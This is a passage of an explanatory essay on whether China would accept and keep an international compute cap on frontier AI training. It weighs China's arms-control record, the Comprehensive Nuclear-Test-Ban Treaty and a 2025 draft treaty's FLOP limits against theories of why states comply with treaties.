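# Would China keep a binding limit on frontier AI? Costs and benefits compared with past arms control

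## What a binding AI limit is, and which treaties China has joined

A binding limit on frontier AI would be an international agreement that forbids its members to train AI models beyond a certain size or capability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Any such agreement would need both the United States and China to join, because most frontier AI is developed there.

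China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, in which states agree to restrict the weapons they build, test, keep or use. That is the government's own count, from *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. Scholars disagree about why China joined. Some think taking part in arms control changed what Chinese officials wanted, or how much they cared about the approval of others. Others think China joined treaties that required it to give up little and brought it large benefits. The disagreement matters for AI because a limit on frontier models might require China to give up a great deal.

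### Compute

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Each complete round of training is called a training run, and the computing power it uses is called compute. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros. A model's first and largest run is called pre-training, and later runs that refine it are called post-training.

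Most proposals limit compute, because anyone who knows the plan for a training run can estimate its FLOP in advance. People worry about what AI models can do, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit ability. But nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

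Compute also has the advantage of being physical. Nvidia's H100, which specialists use as a yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. One chip would take 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at that rate. Ten thousand would in theory take little more than a day, which is why developers link chips by the thousand into clusters inside data centers. A cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide because its buildings and power use reveal it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of their most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. China has an emerging supply chain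 of its own, so this bottleneck may ease.

A compute cap limits how much compute anyone may use for one training run or hold in one place, but compute becomes a less reliable measure of ability over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, if governments left a cap unchanged for three years, developers could then build models under it that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself. A lasting cap would therefore need either regular tightening or some restraint on research, which could limit what Chinese computer scientists may study.

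### A draft from 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and their November 2025 paper contains a complete draft treaty with numbers. They want to delay artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. They believe it could cause human extinction if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share that belief, because it spells out what a strict limit would require of a government. They describe the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

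The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run, including its code and data, and wait for approval before starting. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted. For existing models, a separate rule bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are already public and can't be recalled, but governments could still stop companies from making large changes to them. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

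These ceilings are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and it could not lawfully repeat that run without an exception. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. China would be agreeing to train smaller models than its companies had already trained, which is much harder than promising not to train larger ones.

The draft also limits where chips may be kept, to stop anyone from training in secret. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than a hobbyist would spend. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size is of little use for a banned run. Chips that share a fast enough connection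 count as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings. Each member must submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Moving chips between sites requires 14 days' notice and approval.

The scheme centers on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their draft gives the two countries the only initial seats on an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can veto the technical body. China could therefore block any lasting change to the rules, but it would have less control over its own laboratories. In either country, a mid-sized training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴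 FLOP, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site. Either side may refuse, so an American official could stop such a run in Shanghai.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and in that time it must surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment or put them permanently out of action. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues concede that their exit terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find. After a country withdraws, other members could still sabotage or even bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt as of mid-2025.

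### Four kinds of agreement

Governments could make a much weaker agreement on AI. The weakest option is a statement of principle, which sets out a shared view but provides no way to test compliance. In January 2022, for example, the leaders of China and the four other states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but the statement did not require them to give up any warheads.

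A warning channel requires somewhat more, because each side promises to tell the other about accidents, tests or other events that might look like an attack or spill across borders. China's State Council Information Office notes that China has had such an arrangement with Russia for ballistic missile launches. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

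Under declared and monitored training, developers would report every training run above some threshold and let outsiders check it, so governments would begin to give up secrecy about their own programs. Developers could still build larger models. The closest nuclear equivalent is the safeguards system, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The middle band of the 2025 draft uses this approach but adds a power of refusal, which makes it stricter than monitoring alone.

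A hard cap or halt takes away the capability itself, because nobody may train above the threshold, whatever the purpose or level of inspection. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is a hard cap, apart from any exceptions the technical body may allow.

Scher and colleagues hope that states could start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then work up to the full treaty in stages, as they say arms control has usually done. That may be possible, but a government can accept every step that barely restricts it and still refuse a binding limit. China's consent to a warning channel is therefore weak evidence that it would consent to a cap.

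### China's commitments

A state signs a treaty to show that it means to join, and ratifies it to make the obligations fully binding. A state that missed the signing period can do both at once by acceding. The dates in the table come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008), the country page *China* from UNRCPD (the United Nations' disarmament center for Asia and the Pacific), and the IAEA's legal records. China declined the four treaties at the foot of the table. The annex to the 2025 white paper, which lists every treaty that the government considers China to have joined, omits all four, and a list by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, shows no Chinese membership of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

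| Commitment | Main obligation | Signed | Ratified, acceded or in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA membership | Membership of the international nuclear agency | – | Member from 1 January 1984 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | – | Acceded 15 November 1984 |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Inspection of civilian nuclear facilities that China puts forward | September 1988 | In force 18 September 1989 |
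| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No help to other states in acquiring nuclear weapons | – | Acceded 9 March 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons; destruction of stocks; inspection | January 1993 | Ratified 25 April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | No nuclear test explosions | 24 September 1996 | Not ratified |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Wider reporting to the agency | 31 December 1998 | In force 28 March 2002 |
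| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Declined | – |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | No anti-personnel mines | Declined | – |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | No cluster munitions | Declined | – |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No nuclear weapons | Declined | – |

During the 1990s, China began joining arms control treaties earlier in their life. It had acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention more than nine years after it took effect, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years after. It then ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention four days before that treaty took effect, so it was a member from the first day. Chinese diplomats took part in the test ban talks from their start in January 1994 until the end, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that China was the second state to sign, after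 the United States. These dates fit the view that participation changed Chinese officials, but they also fit the skeptical view that China was by then strong enough to shape treaties to its liking.

The white paper also counts the test ban among the treaties that China has joined, although China has only signed it, according to NTI, and has still not ratified it thirty years later. The treaty has never entered into force. China has also only partly joined the groups of supplier states that coordinate their export controls. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but reports only "contacts" with the equivalent groups for missiles, for chemical and biological materials, and for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

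China has accepted outright bans on some weapons and duties to report and admit inspectors, but none of the treaties in the table limits the number or size of a weapon that China keeps. That gap matters more for AI than the commitments the table lists. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power without limiting its arsenal. China's position has not changed recently. In the 2025 white paper, it does not commit to restricting any specific weapons system, as Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) observed, and it maintains that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should first make drastic cuts.

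None of the numerical limits that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for their FLOP thresholds applied to China. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. In 1991 they agreed to limits that required each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These treaties show that rivals can accept numerical limits, but they are not evidence that China would.

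The closest Chinese precedents for a hard cap on frontier AI are therefore the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons entirely, and the test ban, which would stop an activity that states use to improve their weapons. How useful these treaties are for predicting whether China would accept such a cap and keep to it depends on why China accepted them. It also depends on whether its leaders would see large training runs as similar to nerve gas or as something they badly want to keep.

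## Two readings of China's treaty record

According to the socialization reading, taking part in arms control changed what Chinese officials wanted or how much they cared about others' approval. According to the instrumental reading, China joins and keeps treaties when they serve interests it already has, and otherwise stays out, weakens them or breaches them. Both camps accept that China's conduct changed a great deal after 1980 but disagree about why.

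### Johnston's three processes

*Social States*, by the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2007), makes the fullest case for socialization. Johnston studied how Chinese diplomats behaved in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. China suited the study because it was new to such institutions and its officials held a hard realpolitik outlook, seeing world politics as a contest in which each state must rely on its own power. If contact with other diplomats could soften that outlook, the effect should have been easy to see in Beijing. Johnston divides socialization into mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

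Mimicking is when newcomers to a group copy what the others do because they don't yet know its rules. Johnston finds it in China's first years at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva that China joined around 1980. Chinese diplomats copied other delegations' routines for drafting working papers and began to make technical arguments instead of political speeches. The talks were fast and complicated, so the Foreign Ministry had to build up a staff of specialists. The French political scientist David Ambrosetti (2010), in a review of *Social States*, describes how those specialists came to lead the coordination of Chinese policy, despite competition from the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. None of this required anyone to change their mind about weapons, but it left China with officials whose work depended on its staying in the talks.

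Social influence works through praise and censure. Johnston defined it in an earlier chapter, *Socialization in International Institutions* (2003), as behavior by people who want status and a good image as ends in themselves. People care about a group's opinion only if they identify with the group at least a little. Johnston's main examples are China's signature of the nuclear test ban and its acceptance of tighter rules on landmines, both in 1996. A general who wanted to test a new warhead before the treaty would still want to test it afterward, but the government would have decided that the test was not worth the embarrassment.

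This puts social influence close to the instrumental reading. Johnston himself calls the choice "instrumental" because officials are still weighing consequences, which now include shame and praise. Foot, another reviewer of the book, points out that Johnston deliberately widened socialization to include cooperation without any change of belief. Much of Johnston's evidence could therefore be correct even if no Chinese leader ever changed their mind about weapons. The two readings still differ in one way, because if standing is only a means to trade or investment, China should ignore critics who can neither reward nor punish it. If officials want standing for its own sake, criticism from weak states should also matter, as long as China counts itself among them.

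Persuasion goes further, because it changes what people believe. Persuaded officials keep a treaty because they think it is right or wise, and they would not need a reward. Johnston draws on social psychology to describe three ways persuasion can happen. People may weigh an argument and find it good, they may trust the person making it, or their own views may not yet be fixed. Persuasion is most likely when the subject is new and the speaker is a respected member of a small, close group. It also helps if the listeners have some independence from their superiors, for instance because the issue is technical or the leadership is ignoring it.

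Those conditions fit Chinese diplomats in the 1990s quite well. A senior Chinese analyst told Johnston that before China joined the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asia-Pacific governments, it did not know its interests on many regional questions because it had never had to research them. The conditions would fit negotiations over a compute cap badly, because China's top leaders would follow the talks closely and its companies and armed forces would arrive with firm views.

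The regional forum is also Johnston's main case of persuasion, and the 2003 chapter sets out what each theory predicts. If power explains everything, Chinese suspicion of the forum should not fade, and officials should value it only as a tool against the United States. If China is responding to incentives, it should cooperate when others offer rewards or threaten penalties, or when it learns that membership does it no harm. If persuasion is at work, the officials most exposed to the forum should become its strongest supporters, and their ideas about security should move toward the forum's.

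Johnston concludes that persuasion occurred, but Ambrosetti finds this the weakest part of the book. It relies on official speeches and media coverage, which are poor guides to what people believe, and the evidence cannot easily rule out the possibility that China simply wanted a counterweight to American pressure. The forum also asked very little of its members. At its August 1995 meeting, it encouraged them to publish statements of their defense policy if they wished. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, note that China issued a paper on arms control about three months later, and that most of the information in it was already public. A government might issue such a paper because it had been persuaded or because it saw that doing so required little.

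The study has two further limits. First, it relies largely on more than 120 interviews about officials who served long before Xi Jinping came to power. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson, 2012) reports that the interviews were anonymous and took place between 1996 and 2001. Second, as Foot stresses, the study concerns individuals and small groups, so even a thoroughly persuaded diplomat would still have to persuade the leadership and the army.

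### Can standing be separated from power?

Ambrosetti's more basic objection is that Johnston separates reputation too sharply from material power. Officials can use a good reputation to get resources from their own state, so an apparent wish for esteem may partly be a wish for budgets and posts. Powerful states can also help produce what looks like worldwide disapproval, so a government that seems to give in to world opinion may be giving in to pressure from those states.

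The months before China stopped nuclear testing allow a rough check. Japan suspended the grant portion of its aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. When China tested again in July 1996, Japan also considered withholding low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. China then announced that it would stop testing and signed the treaty in September. Later that year the two governments opened talks on a loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China had called off a test in autumn 1995 partly to protect its aid.

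Here the moral criticism and the financial pressure came from the same government at the same time, as Ambrosetti would expect. The other half of the objection also has some support. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry gained a department devoted entirely to arms control, which gave the diplomats who had worked to protect China's image an institution of their own.

Money probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, also protested, and President Jiang Zemin publicly acknowledged their worries even though they had far less to withhold than Japan did. When China announced that it would stop testing, it presented the decision partly as a response to the many states without nuclear weapons. Governments say such things for effect, but China's choice of audience is still informative. Censure most likely added something to the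 material pressure, though we can't tell from this episode how much. An analysis that lists Japan's disapproval as lost standing and its frozen aid as lost money may therefore count much the same act of pressure twice.

### American incentives and pressure

The best evidence for the instrumental reading comes from nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons and missiles from spreading to more countries. In the early 1980s Chinese organizations sold nuclear equipment abroad without international safeguards, and China directly assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Twenty years later China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) argues that American policy explains the major changes better than any other single factor. Washington offered trade, technology and better relations, and threatened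 or imposed penalties when China's exports continued. By 2002 the United States had sanctioned China six times over exports related to weapons of mass destruction.

Some of this was close to a straightforward exchange, in which nobody had to change their beliefs. In 1997 China adopted controls on nuclear exports and promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, a promise that went beyond what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Medeiros (2001) recounts in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that the United States agreed in return to bring into effect a long-dormant agreement that opened the way to nuclear trade between the two countries. China gave up some foreign business and influence and got access to American technology.

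Medeiros qualifies this claim by distinguishing major influence, where China probably would not have moved without American intervention, from supportive influence, where Washington sped up or deepened a change already in progress. Most of the successes involved supportive influence. China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, owed much to events outside its relationship with the United States. The Soviet-American arms race was easing, and developing countries were dropping their objections to the treaty, which weakened China's long-standing complaint that it was unfair to them.

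The cases of major influence mostly involved missiles, and China kept those promises poorly. Under sanctions in the early 1990s, it agreed to follow the basic guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. It then interpreted the promise narrowly, and its firms kept helping missile programs in Pakistan and Iran. Few Chinese officials accepted the guidelines as an international norm. Many saw their country's pledges as political favors that depended on relations with Washington, especially on American arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros concludes from the contrast with nuclear exports that acceptance of a norm is "fundamental to sustained change" in China's behavior.

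That conclusion is awkward for a purely instrumental reading, because it suggests that a promise won through inducements lasts only as long as the inducements do. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the missile pledges both rested on unpopular norms and went against China's interests. China's missile industry had persistent reasons to keep exporting, and missile sales served Chinese policy in South Asia and the Middle East. The two readings can also describe the same events, since American policy was partly a source of socialization. Beginning in the early 1980s, Stanford University and other American institutions trained Chinese arms control specialists, and Medeiros credits that community with spreading support for nonproliferation inside China.

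Medeiros's cases are also a limited guide to AI because they mostly concern what China sold to others. A government can stop selling missile parts to Pakistan and keep all its own missiles, but a compute cap would restrict what China could build for itself.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and in the 1990s several scholars of international law found this encouraging. They argued that governments rarely break agreements on purpose, and that breaches happen because the text is vague, a state lacks the means to comply, or circumstances change. They therefore favored discussion and technical help, and saw little use for punishment. This view fits the socialization reading.

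Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply with a story about two school orchestras. One loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes at concerts than the other, perhaps because it has switched to easier pieces. A school board member who only counts mistakes could wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless. Governments likewise choose their own treaties and tend to avoid the ones they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties required modest changes.

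The board member needs a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose depth, which is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed, or from the trend before that. By this measure some famous agreements look shallow. The 1972 Soviet-American interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two countries already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

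Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues show why with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain from a joint cut, but each would gain even more by secretly keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If countries respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for a time, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but larger cuts need longer suspensions. At the discount rate they chose, even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

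The historical record reasonably supports the argument. When governments agreed on deeper trade liberalization in the 1990s, they also made the new World Trade Organization's rulings much harder to block. The Washington Naval Treaty was ambitious and weakly enforced, and it was violated more often than most treaties. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers each displaced about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000.

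The nuclear reductions at the end of the Cold War are harder to explain with this theory. The first START treaty cut warheads by 40 percent without strong penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its old plans are a poor baseline for judging what Moscow gave up. This is plausible, but it means the theory relies heavily on a comparison that no one can check.

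If China's past treaties required little of it, its good compliance is weak evidence of how it would behave under a harder one. Both a government persuaded of the value of arms control and a purely self-interested one would keep an easy treaty. Only a demanding treaty can distinguish them, because it gives the self-interested government a reason to refuse, bargain the terms down or cheat.

### What China would gain and lose

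It helps to write the considerations down as an inequality. China's leaders do not calculate this way, and the terms have no common unit, but the notation shows where the two readings disagree. Joining a limit pays when:

**S + R + K > E + P + V + O**

| Term | Meaning | What it might include under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| S | Security from a rival's restraint and lower shared danger | American laboratories also stop, and an accident becomes less likely |
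| R | Standing | Credit for restraint, or avoiding blame for blocking a deal |
| K | Side benefits | Access to technology, or an end to some sanctions |
| E | Economic cost | Growth lost because companies train smaller models |
| P | Lost relative position | China stuck behind a rival that is already ahead |
| V | Secrets exposed by inspection | Foreign officials inside Chinese data centers |
| O | Military options given up | Weapons or intelligence tools that larger models would have made possible |

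Each term is measured against what would happen without an agreement. A treaty's depth therefore mainly affects E, P and O, which are all zero if the treaty changes nothing. If a cap slowed the United States more than China, China's relative position would improve, so P would be negative and count in favor of joining.

If S is 4 and R and K are each 1, the benefits total 6. If the costs total 3, China should join on either reading, so an observer could not tell from its joining which reading is correct. If the costs are 10 instead, China stays out. But if its officials value standing for its own sake, R might be 6, which would raise the benefits to 11, and China would join. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

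Social influence therefore works by making R large. Its weakness as a basis for a costly treaty is that R depends on an audience. R should be large when nearly every state supports an agreement and China would be conspicuous as the lone holdout, but small when few governments care or when China discounts the critics' opinions.

Persuasion adds a motive that does not depend on these payoffs. Officials who believed that no country should build superintelligence might accept a cap even if the right-hand side were larger. But people can also be persuaded of facts. If Chinese leaders became convinced that large training runs might kill their own citizens, they would see more value in S, and self-interest could then lead them to join. So a Chinese government that took AI risk seriously and signed a cap would not prove the socialization reading right, because it might have learned something new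 about the danger while its goals stayed the same.

The readings also differ over what happens as China grows stronger. Avery Goldstein, writing in the same 2003 volume as Johnston, explained China's cooperative diplomacy after 1996 as a strategy of reassurance. China was still relatively weak and did not want to frighten its neighbors into combining against it. Goldstein expected the strategy to last for decades, but thought China might drop it if its power rose dramatically and it no longer needed to reassure anyone. China is much closer to that point in 2026 than it was in 2003. If Goldstein's explanation is right, China should now be willing to give up less for a good reputation than it was in the 1990s. If officials instead absorbed cooperative habits and beliefs, those should fade more slowly.

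### When cheating pays

A government that has joined a treaty still has to decide whether to keep it. Let d be the chance that others detect a secret breach, G the gain if they don't, and L the loss if they do. Cheating pays when:

**(1 − d)G > dL**

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, and the right side is the loss multiplied by the chance of being caught. Solving for d shows that cheating is no longer worthwhile once d reaches G / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, that is 10/40, so a 0.25 chance of detection removes the incentive. If the gain is much larger, with G = 60 and L unchanged, the threshold rises to 60/90, or about 0.67, and inspectors would have to catch two breaches in every three. Alternatively, raising the penalty to L = 180 would bring the threshold back down to 0.25. These figures are also illustrative.

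The condition follows the same logic as the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, who write that a punishment works only if it hurts the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. L is the response a government expects, which may be much milder than anything the treaty threatens. One historian they cite found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations, so d was low, and that domestic politics kept it from responding to some of those it did know about, so L was low too.

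For a compute cap, both d and G would depend on the size of the breach. A small cluster is harder to find, which lowers d, but it is also of little use for a banned training run, which lowers G. A cap becomes fragile if better algorithms let developers do dangerous work on clusters small enough to hide.

G could also be near zero or negative. Downs and colleagues assume that each side would like to cheat while the other complies, and they accept that enforcement matters much less where that is not true. If both governments believed that a model above the ceiling might escape their control, neither would want to build one secretly, and a very deep agreement could hold with modest inspection. But G would be enormous if either side thought it could control the model and use it to dominate the other.

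The condition describes a government that decides to cheat, but companies can also breach an agreement without their government's approval. Medeiros found that Chinese companies sometimes continued nuclear and missile business with old customers in Iran and Pakistan without such approval, and that weak export controls made this easier. A Chinese AI company could likewise exceed a limit that Beijing meant to keep. Better domestic supervision would help prevent this, while foreign threats against Beijing would help only if they led it to police its companies more strictly.

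Social influence and persuasion also differ more in their effect on secret breaches than in their effect on the decision to join. A government that fears embarrassment is embarrassed only if someone finds out, so its concern for standing raises L but does not restrain a breach that it expects to hide. A government that believes in the rule has a reason to comply even when no one is looking. If China's cooperation has rested mainly on social influence, a cap would need nearly as much inspection as it would for a government that cared only about material gain.

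## What arms control treaties cost China

China stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed only underground tests, and denounced it as a fraud. China was then a year away from its first nuclear explosion, so joining would have halted its weapons program just before it succeeded. In March 1986 China announced that it would no longer test in the atmosphere. It gave up almost nothing by doing so, because it had already proved its main warhead designs, could test underground, and had not tested in the atmosphere for more than five years.

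The instrumental reading predicts this. The best candidate for an exception is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground explosions. With it, China agreed for the first time to cap its own weapons in a treaty whose members could check compliance.

### What China lost by stopping

China stopped nuclear testing with far less experience than its rivals. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, counts 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia, and 46 for China. Britain had carried out only 45, but it also received American data. Gill and Medeiros count 45 Chinese tests, and the difference may come from a June 1996 explosion that reportedly involved two devices.

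Weapons designers use test data to predict how a warhead will behave after they change it or it ages. With less data, China would find it harder to modify the core of a weapon and trust the result. It also had fewer experienced designers, weaker computer simulations and less money for routine checks on its stockpile.

The test ban also made it harder for China to develop lighter warheads. American intelligence agencies judged that China would need more tests to build a compact warhead like the American W-88, or to put several warheads on one mobile missile. The other four recognized nuclear powers had already mastered multiple warheads. But the forecast now looks wrong, because in 2019 China paraded the DF-41, a mobile missile that the US Defense Department says can carry more than one warhead. The ban may have made that work slower or more expensive, but it did not prevent it.

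The treaty's ban on explosions of any size helped China's relative position. The United States at first wanted to keep the right to tests with a yield below four pounds of TNT. The other nuclear powers objected because they lacked the data and expertise to learn much from explosions that small. In August 1995 the United States gave way and accepted the full ban, giving up tests it could have used better than any other country.

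### A test series with an end date

China's weapons scientists had been preparing for a nuclear test ban for ten years. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis 2004), a doctoral study of Chinese nuclear policy, traces the preparations to a pause in testing that began after December 1984. Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two former directors of a leading warhead design institute, worried that the United States might soon agree to a complete ban. China had shown in the early 1980s that it could make smaller warheads, but it had not yet turned the principle into a usable weapon. Deng, who was dying, asked the physicist Hu Side to write a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

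The report, dated 2 April 1986, concluded that American and Soviet warheads were already close to their theoretical limits, so the two superpowers could accept a test ban for political reasons and lose little. It recommended that China test faster and finish a small warhead before a ban took effect. The Central Committee approved the plan, and testing resumed in June 1987.

In September 1992 China reportedly used a small explosion to successfully test a compact fission device that would set off a hydrogen bomb. The warhead was meant for the DF-31, a new mobile missile. China tested the full warhead in October 1993 and promised the same month to help complete a test ban "no later than 1996". Early in 1994 Chinese officials said five or six tests remained, and China went on to conduct six. A State Department memorandum from February 1994 recorded evidence that China planned to suspend testing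 in 1996, and Chinese negotiators later told Lewis they had instructions not to accept a ban before then.

Part of this account comes from Chinese biographies of the country's weapons pioneers, which may exaggerate their foresight. But the American memorandum and the announced number of tests, which both date from before anyone knew how the talks would end, support the same account.

The pace of testing is also consistent with China working to a deadline. Gill and Medeiros calculate that China conducted six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about double its usual rate. It had never before tested twice a year for three years in a row, and it tested in July and August, outside its normal season.

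Gallagher, however, cites experts from China's weapons laboratory and its army who said that the ban cut a planned series of tests short. Both accounts could be right if the laboratories hoped for more tests than the leadership had approved. In that case, China's leaders gave up tests that their scientists wanted but that they themselves had not planned. The scientists also had some reason to emphasize their sacrifice.

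### The demand for peaceful explosions

During the talks, China insisted on an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for jobs such as mining and digging canals. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not renounce a promising technology forever, but hardly anyone agreed. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions and given them up after they raised environmental concerns and brought little economic benefit. A peaceful nuclear device is essentially a bomb, so an exemption would have let governments continue weapons research while calling it peaceful.

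Rebecca Johnson, a campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, describes in her history *Unfinished Business* (2009) how China's demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions failed. In spring 1995, 41 states backed an Australian paper which noted that nobody had demonstrated any benefit from such explosions. China wanted to reserve the exemption for the five recognized nuclear powers. India, its rival, then complicated this by proposing to include any state that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, which was how India described its own 1974 test.

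In February 1996, China got unexpected help from Iran, which proposed allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in exceptional cases if four-fifths of the treaty's members agreed. Several governments liked this compromise until campaigners pointed out that it would give weapons laboratories a permanent excuse to keep designing devices. By the end of March, most delegations had turned against it.

On 6 June Sha said China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canadian diplomats then helped China find wording that everyone could accept. The resulting clause lets any member ask a review conference to consider such explosions, but the conference must agree by consensus, and so must a later conference called to amend the treaty. Because a single objector can block the proposal at either stage, China gave up any realistic prospect of using the clause.

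Most negotiators at first thought China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions was a bargaining chip, though Rebecca Johnson writes that some began to doubt this as China staked more prestige on it. Lewis counts the demand among three "treaty-killing" proposals that China used to prevent an early agreement. The other two were an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an expensive international network of satellites. The timing supports Lewis's view. China gave way on peaceful explosions in the same week that it carried out its second-to-last nuclear test and announced that only one more would follow. China gave up little by dropping the demand once it no longer needed to delay the treaty.

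### Who paid at home

The burden of the ban fell mainly on the army and the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Gill and Medeiros, these institutions argued that China was "not technically ready" for a ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. They feared that American missile defenses would improve while the United States kept its warheads reliable through well-funded simulation and laboratory work. The Foreign Ministry disagreed, arguing that China's image as a responsible power was at stake, and that signing would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth and encourage further cuts by Washington and Moscow.

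The leadership sided with the diplomats, although the two sides' views overlapped somewhat. Zou Yunhua, an army officer who served on the Chinese delegation, had written in 1994 that a test ban was inevitable. In July 1996, the government's announcement that it was ending testing included a long tribute to the scientists, workers and soldiers who had built the arsenal.

Gill and Medeiros found that officials defended the decision on the test ban as good for China's national interests and did not appeal to a new idea of cooperative security. That counts against persuasion as the explanation, but it is compatible with social influence, since a government can regard its reputation as a national interest. The losing side was small, worked for the state and already had its new warhead. No Chinese company lost a market because of the ban. A compute cap would create far more losers, including some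 of the country's most valuable firms.

### How much censure China faced

On 11 May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely. In the same package, the nuclear powers promised to show "utmost restraint" in testing until a test ban took effect. Four days later China exploded a bomb of roughly 100 kilotons. Rebecca Johnson reports that China had planned the test for early May, during the treaty conference, but postponed it after diplomats from the other nuclear powers intervened.

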